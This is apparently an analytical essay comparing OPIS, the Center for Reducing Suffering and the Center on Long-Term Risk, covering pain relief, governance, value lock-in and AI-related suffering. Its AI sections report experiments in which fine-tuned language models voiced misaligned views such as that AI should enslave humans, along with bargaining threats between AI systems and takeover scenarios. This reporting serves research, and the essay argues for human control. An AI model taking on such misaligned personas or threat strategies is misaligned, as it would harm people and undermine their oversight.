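OPIS also campaigns for access to morphine, whose value for severe pain is much less disputed. According to Leighton's funding appeal, *Relieving extreme physical pain in humans*, OPIS took up the issue after a Lancet Commission report on how many people lack access to the drug. After OPIS organised a panel at the UN Human Rights Council in 2018, the palliative care association Hospice Burkina approached the organisation. Medicus Mundi's *The Initiative to launch Palliative Care in Burkina Faso* reports that morphine was rarely available in Burkina Faso and that cancer patients often died in agony.

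OPIS then organised a national conference with Hospice Burkina and the health ministry, and paid for it through crowdfunding. More than 100 people attended, according to *Palliative Care Development in Burkina Faso* (Lankoandé, Ouédraogo and colleagues, 2021). The health minister promised to carry out the conference's recommendations, according to OPIS's *Burkina Faso takes major step forward on palliative care and pain relief*. Some governments worry that people will misuse morphine. Leighton, writing online as jonleighton, answers that Uganda has successfully distributed it in a diluted oral form, which is much less useful to people with a drug dependence.

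At the conference, Leighton said the real measure of success would be the number of patients spared pain, but OPIS has not published that number. Years later, *It's a Start!*, from the international hospice association IAHPC, still described Burkina Faso as short of palliative care and essential medicines. The conference may have helped put the issue on the government's agenda, but there is no evidence that it got morphine to more patients.

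### Compassionate governance

Leighton came to think that OPIS could do more good by changing how governments set their priorities than by campaigning on one condition at a time. In June 2025 OPIS published a guide, *Compassionate Governance*, which covers subjects from conflict resolution to AI regulation.

One of its main proposals is wider use of citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public study an issue, hear from experts and make recommendations. Elections make voters choose between whole party platforms, so a voter who dislikes factory farming may still support a party that protects it. An assembly can consider farming separately. In the RSPCA's *Animal Futures*, an assembly of 44 people in Britain called for stronger protections for pets and a more compassionate farming system. This suggests that ordinary people will support animal welfare once they have studied it, although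 the RSPCA, which commissioned the assembly, is an animal charity. The recommendations were also only advisory, as Participedia notes, so the RSPCA's project doesn't show that assemblies change what happens on farms.

The guide also favors replacing first-past-the-post elections, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority, so that governments represent people better and respond to more of their needs. Leighton adds that people who feel heard tend to become more responsive to others, which could make cooperation easier. This proposal has a weaker link to suffering, because cluster headache patients would still be a tiny minority under any voting system, animals can't vote, and a parliament that perfectly represented voters who wanted cheap meat might keep factory farms.

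In his other work, Leighton favors policies that target suffering directly, including better access to pain relief, an end to the abuse of farmed animals and a moratorium on creating artificial systems that might be conscious. These policies don't depend on voters becoming kinder after a reform, but someone still has to persuade governments to adopt them.

Leighton also wants governments to measure suffering. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year, which combines length of life with health, but brief agony can almost disappear in a yearly figure. A patient who has three hours of attacks a day for 60 days spends 180 hours, or 7.5 days, in agony, but this is only 2% of a year. Leighton therefore proposes counting "Days Lived with Extreme Suffering", meaning suffering that people rate at least 9 out of 10. OPIS cites an estimate that cluster headaches cause about 3 million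 such days a year. The measure's weakness, as Leighton acknowledges, is that one person may rate suffering 9 that another would rate 6.

### Should anyone lock in compassionate values?

Leighton also hopes that compassionate institutions will last. He therefore disagrees with the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, about value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched almost permanently.

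In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that humanity should delay any lock-in, perhaps for centuries, while it works out what is right. People a century ago would have locked in many values that now seem terrible, and we are probably making mistakes of our own. Trying to lock in values through advanced AI could also mean losing control of the AI. If everyone knew that lock-in was ruled out, rival powers would have less reason to race for it and neglect safety.

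Leighton doubts that we have centuries. A totalitarian government could use AI to entrench itself much sooner, and those who had chosen to wait would then live under its values. He thinks we already know enough to begin: extreme suffering is terrible whoever experiences it, people have needs that society should meet, and cooperation usually works better than conflict. He would put these principles into practice now so that they become normal. If a future AI learns its values from human behavior, the way people treat animals today could matter a great deal.

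His best point is that waiting is a policy that someone must protect. If people wanted to reflect for 300 years, they would need institutions strong enough to stop a dictator from ending the discussion, and those institutions would have to entrench some values, such as tolerance and free debate.

But Leighton's uncertainty supports MacAskill's case for delay. MacAskill lists which beings matter morally as an unanswered question. This puzzles Leighton, who thinks any being that can suffer matters. Yet he doesn't know whether worms, oysters or computers can suffer, and permanent rules would have to include or exclude them. Rules that wrongly excluded a kind of mind could allow enormous suffering and would be hard to correct. Permanent rules based on his claim that bliss can never outweigh agony would carry a similar risk, since many thoughtful people reject that claim.

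The two positions are closest on modest protections. A government could make torture very hard to legalise while leaving later generations free to extend the ban to more kinds of beings. MacAskill's objection is much stronger against entrenching all of xNU+.

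## Who does what on suffering connected with AI

All three organizations worry about AI, but they don't all work on the same problem. AI systems might cause suffering to people and animals, for example by helping farmers crowd more chickens into a shed. They might also suffer themselves, if machines can suffer. And AI systems acting for rival owners might fight or carry out threats, causing enormous harm to bystanders. These problems overlap, since the bystanders could be other machines, but a ban on cruel farming software wouldn't stop two AI systems from threatening each other.

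| Problem | CLR | CRS | OPIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering that AI causes to people and animals | Experiments on malicious traits in language models | Research and essays on AI governance, including animals | Appeals to policymakers and the public |
| Suffering of AI systems | Outside its two main agendas | Essays on AI welfare and basic rights | Calls for a moratorium on possibly conscious AI |
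| Conflict between AI systems | Theory of bargaining, tests of current models | Names cooperative AI as a neglected research area | Lists AI warfare among the risks |

No public agreement appears to divide the work this way. The table shows a pattern in the groups' stated priorities, and people often work in more than one area. The reference entry *Risks of astronomical suffering* names the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) as the two effective altruist organizations focused on s-risk research, and associates CLR with AI safety. In its strategic plan, CRS cites CLR's work as an exception to the general neglect of suffering, and shares credit with CLR for the article on malevolent leaders. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" for one of CLR's main technical ideas in 2017, three years before he co-founded CRS. Caspar Oesterheld had proposed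 the idea at CLR in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*.

### Malicious traits in language models

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how language models, the systems behind chatbots, could acquire traits such as spitefulness, sadism and a taste for punishment. It does so because a sadistic AI might keep people alive to hurt them, whereas an AI that cared nothing for people might kill them all. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats these traits as parts of "personas", bundles of tendencies that go together in the text a model learns from. If developers accidentally train a model to show one trait, it may also acquire others in the bundle.

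The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments by Jan Betley, Niels Warncke of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) and colleagues, which CLR's *Research* page summarizes. They gave several models extra training on code with hidden security flaws. The models then began giving disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including claims that AI should enslave humans. In some cases up to half of the answers were misaligned, meaning that they went against what the developers wanted. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user requested insecure code for a security class. The models seem to have learned how to write bad code and also something about the kind of character who would secretly write it.

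Even harmless examples can have this effect. In a later experiment, a researcher trained GPT-4.1 on expressions of unpopular taste in things like music and architecture, and 15.9% of its answers to the original test questions were misaligned.

CLR has also helped develop a partial remedy called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a toy test, every example answer was in Spanish and capital letters, and the added instruction was "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model used capitals but still answered in English. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general habits. However, instructions similar to those used in training can bring the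 unwanted trait back.

These results show that malice can appear by accident, but that is far from an s-risk. A chatbot that recommends enslaving humanity in answer to a test question may have no lasting wish to do it, and certainly lacks the power. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) call persona research "a bit of a bet" that the first very powerful systems will resemble today's. Heavy training by trial and error could produce minds unlike any human character, or favor certain traits so strongly that work on personas couldn't remove them. They reply that they know of nothing else researchers could study now that would be much more likely to apply to future systems.

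A more direct experiment would test whether competition makes models spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes unpublished work in which researchers trained models on zero-sum games to study this. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the organization decided to concentrate specifically on malevolent personas, which are closer to the danger that motivates the experiments.

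### Threats between AI systems

AI systems could cause terrible suffering without malice if they bargained badly. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni considers AIs that can make binding commitments that others can verify, for example by handing control to a successor with fixed instructions. Two such AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before seeing the other's commitment. Neither could then back down, even though their demands would add up to 120%.

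A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. One version uses a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of its real ones.

Here is an invented example. System B wants something worth 10 units from system A, and threatens to torture simulated people, whom A cares about, unless A hands it over. Carrying out the threat would cost B 5 units and A 1,000. Suppose A gives in 80% of the time. The expected results are:

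- B: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7
- A: −0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −208

Now suppose that A first builds a successor that also hates something harmless, such as the manufacture of purple cubes. The successor gives in to threats about cubes exactly as often as A would have given in to threats of torture. If making the cubes would cost B only 4 units, B will prefer to threaten that:

- B: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2
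- A, by its original values: −0.8 × 10 − 0 = −8

Both sides do better and nobody tortures anyone. B still extorts A just as often, so the method doesn't make the outcome fair. Part of its appeal is that A and B don't have to agree on what would be fair.

Another version changes what happens when talks fail. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, A demands 50% of the influence over a successor's values, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Both could keep their demands but agree that, if they don't reach a deal, each will try to take over without doomsday devices. They might even simulate a war and accept the result.

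The main difficulty is that each side may demand more if failed talks do less harm, just as insurance can make people careless. For example, if a breakdown used to make each side lose 100 units and now makes it lose 10, the agreement reduces their expected losses only if breakdowns become less than ten times as common. DiGiovanni therefore wants each party to make the same demands as it would have if the other had refused to take part, but researchers haven't settled what that condition should be. The parties might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements and have to bargain over those.

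DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default. The risk is that someone will accidentally rule them out first. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed all humans, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule these methods out, determine when AIs would choose to use them, and persuade AI companies to keep the option open. It also wants to prepare AI systems to help with the research.

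The value of this work depends on how likely such accidents are, which is hard to estimate. The effort is also very small. CLR says limited capacity is holding it back, and only one of its eight summer fellows in 2026 worked on safe Pareto improvements, compared with six on personas.

CLR supports some work outside these agendas through an affiliates program, which pays researchers to pursue their own ideas on one-year contracts. Four had joined by November 2026, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026). For this program, CLR is most interested in agential (deliberately caused) s-risks.

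### Governance and field-building

CRS works mainly on deciding which problems matter most and getting more people to study them. In 2026 it proposed a field called suffering-focused AI governance, the study of how rules and institutions for AI could best reduce suffering. Much of its work would be re-examining proposals that others make for different reasons. For example, if a government restricted AI-designed weapons for national security, researchers in this field would ask whether the rule also reduces suffering or could do so with changes. CRS would choose problems by how important they are, how solvable they are and how few people work on them.

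Its work on animals is the most concrete so far. Stewart's *The Animal Gap in AI Governance* describes a review that he and Ronen Bar carried out in 2025. They examined six European Union and United Nations documents on AI, chosen for their influence and as models for new proposals, and looked for any concern for animals or possibly sentient machines. The EU's ethics guidelines, its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and a UNESCO recommendation briefly mention animals or "non-human welfare". The EU's AI Act and two UN documents contain nothing substantial about them. Serbia's was the only national AI policy they found that mentions animals.

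Six documents aren't a representative sample of AI policy, and animals may have protection under other laws. EU treaty law already requires "full regard" for animal welfare in technology policy. Stewart wants the AI Act to reflect this by including harm to animals in required risk assessments and banning AI systems that directly inflict suffering on them. But a ban on direct harm wouldn't cover software that could increase suffering indirectly by making a farm more profitable.

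CRS also considers the welfare of AI systems themselves in *The AI Welfare Question*, which describes a program at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to look for signs of distress or preference in its systems. Kyle Fish, a researcher there, put the chance that current models have some conscious experience at 20%. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has called such efforts "premature" and "dangerous" because they could feed public delusion. CRS thinks that ignoring real suffering would probably be a far worse mistake than protecting machines that feel nothing. That seems plausible if companies run billions of sentient systems, but money spent protecting unfeeling machines could instead help animals that almost certainly do suffer.

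*Basic Rights for AIs*, from the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), proposes a narrow protection for AI systems, modeled on the ban on torture in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It would not give them votes, property or freedom from human control. CRS thinks this narrow version avoids most of the objection that broad rights would make AI harder to control.

I think a rule protecting AI systems from suffering would avoid fewer problems than CRS suggests. CRS says it might require audits of how companies train their systems and limits on experiments that could plausibly cause suffering. Safety researchers sometimes make models behave badly on purpose, as CLR does when it studies malicious personas. If those models might suffer, the rule could restrict research that helps people keep AI under control. It would also be hard to enforce until someone has a reliable way to tell what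 makes a machine suffer.

### Is CRS still agnostic about AI?

The Center for Reducing Suffering says in its strategic plan that it is agnostic about how best to influence powerful AI, because it doesn't know whether, when or in what form such systems will emerge. Its *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* gives arguments for and against that focus. AI could entrench harmful values, intensify conflict or create minds that suffer, and people may have only a limited time to steer it. But progress may slow down, many people already work on AI, and a small group of altruists may have little influence over an industry with strong economic incentives. Even technical success could do harm, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner is also more useful to a cruel owner.

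Doubts about the technology are now the weakest objection to making AI the main focus, because AI has kept improving quickly. The other objections would apply even if everyone agreed that AI will transform the world. CRS recommends taking AI seriously without letting it dominate people's work, and favors building a field and researching neglected subjects such as artificial suffering.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) wants to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance. In January 2027 it will start a working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange (SAGE). These plans are consistent with its agnosticism, because an organization can doubt every current proposal and still fund research to find better ones. But CRS has about three full-time equivalents, so one or two full-time hires would make up 25% to 40% of the enlarged staff. If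 both worked on AI, it would be hard to describe AI as just one of CRS's many interests.

### An appeal to policymakers

OPIS has no technical program on AI. It tries to persuade policymakers and the public that preventing suffering should guide how societies use the technology. In July 2026 its founder, Jonathan Leighton, and David Veldran of CRS published a joint paper aimed at policymakers and AI developers. Leighton and Veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argue that AI governance has largely overlooked large-scale suffering, and that the underlying problem is society's values more than its technology. They describe three kinds of risk:

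- **Human misuse of AI**, such as mass surveillance, autonomous weapons or more intensive factory farming.
- **Uncontrolled misaligned AI**, which might exploit people as resources or make them suffer to force compliance.
- **Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values**, which might faithfully preserve today's priorities, including indifference to farmed animals.

Leighton and Veldran present AI aligned with flawed values as an overlooked category, but some of its scenarios closely resemble those for misaligned AI. Both categories include an AI that causes suffering while pursuing another goal. If an AI took over the world's food supply and built vast, miserable chicken farms, the chickens would suffer just as much whether or not its designers approved.

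The distinction is still useful because the two cases need different remedies. Better engineering might have prevented the farms if the designers are horrified, but it would only give satisfied designers more of what they wanted. The idea isn't new, though. DiGiovanni had already written for CLR that aligning AI with human intentions is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks, and Stewart describes an AI takeover in which the AI shares most people's indifference to animals.

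"Misuse" is a less helpful label because most governments treat factory farming as an ordinary business. By prevailing standards, a company that uses AI to expand factory farming isn't misusing it. The company is acting on the flawed values that Leighton and Veldran blame, and humans are fully in control.

They ask governments and developers to make suffering prevention a priority, assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep AI under responsible human control, and cooperate internationally around compassionate values. The call for human control seems to conflict with their concern about human values. If those values are the problem, human control might let people scale up the cruelty they already accept.

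The best defense of human control over AI is that people can change their minds. A society that controls its AI can abolish factory farms later, while an uncontrolled AI might preserve them forever. Trusting a supposedly compassionate AI to overrule people would also be dangerous. Leighton and Veldran themselves list the "benevolent" elimination of sentient life as a risk, which is close to the conclusion critics draw from negative utilitarianism.

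Human control therefore makes sense as a way to keep mistakes correctable, but only if enough people share it. Stewart describes a small group that uses AI to seize permanent power and then ignores animals. Humans would still be in control, but nobody outside the group could correct them. For human control to be "responsible", governments would need to decide who holds the controllers to account.

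### Overlaps and gaps

The groups' interests overlap most on how AI could go badly for animals and on worst-case AI safety. Stewart sketched his scenarios for animals with Niki Dupuis, now a CLR affiliate, and CRS recommends more research on cooperative AI, which CLR already does. Some duplication could be useful in such a small field if it lets one group catch another's mistakes.

The largest gap is in research on whether AI systems can suffer. CRS argues for protections and Leighton for a moratorium, but both proposals depend on evidence that other organizations would have to produce. CLR's experiments don't provide it because they measure how models behave, and a model can show spiteful or distressed behavior without feeling anything.

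There is also a gap between CLR's bargaining theory and government policy. CLR is preparing its case for technical staff at AI companies, but some of the most dangerous threats could be those that military AI systems make against each other. The researchers CRS hopes to hire could work on rules for these systems, if CRS raises the money and decides that this work matters more than work on space.
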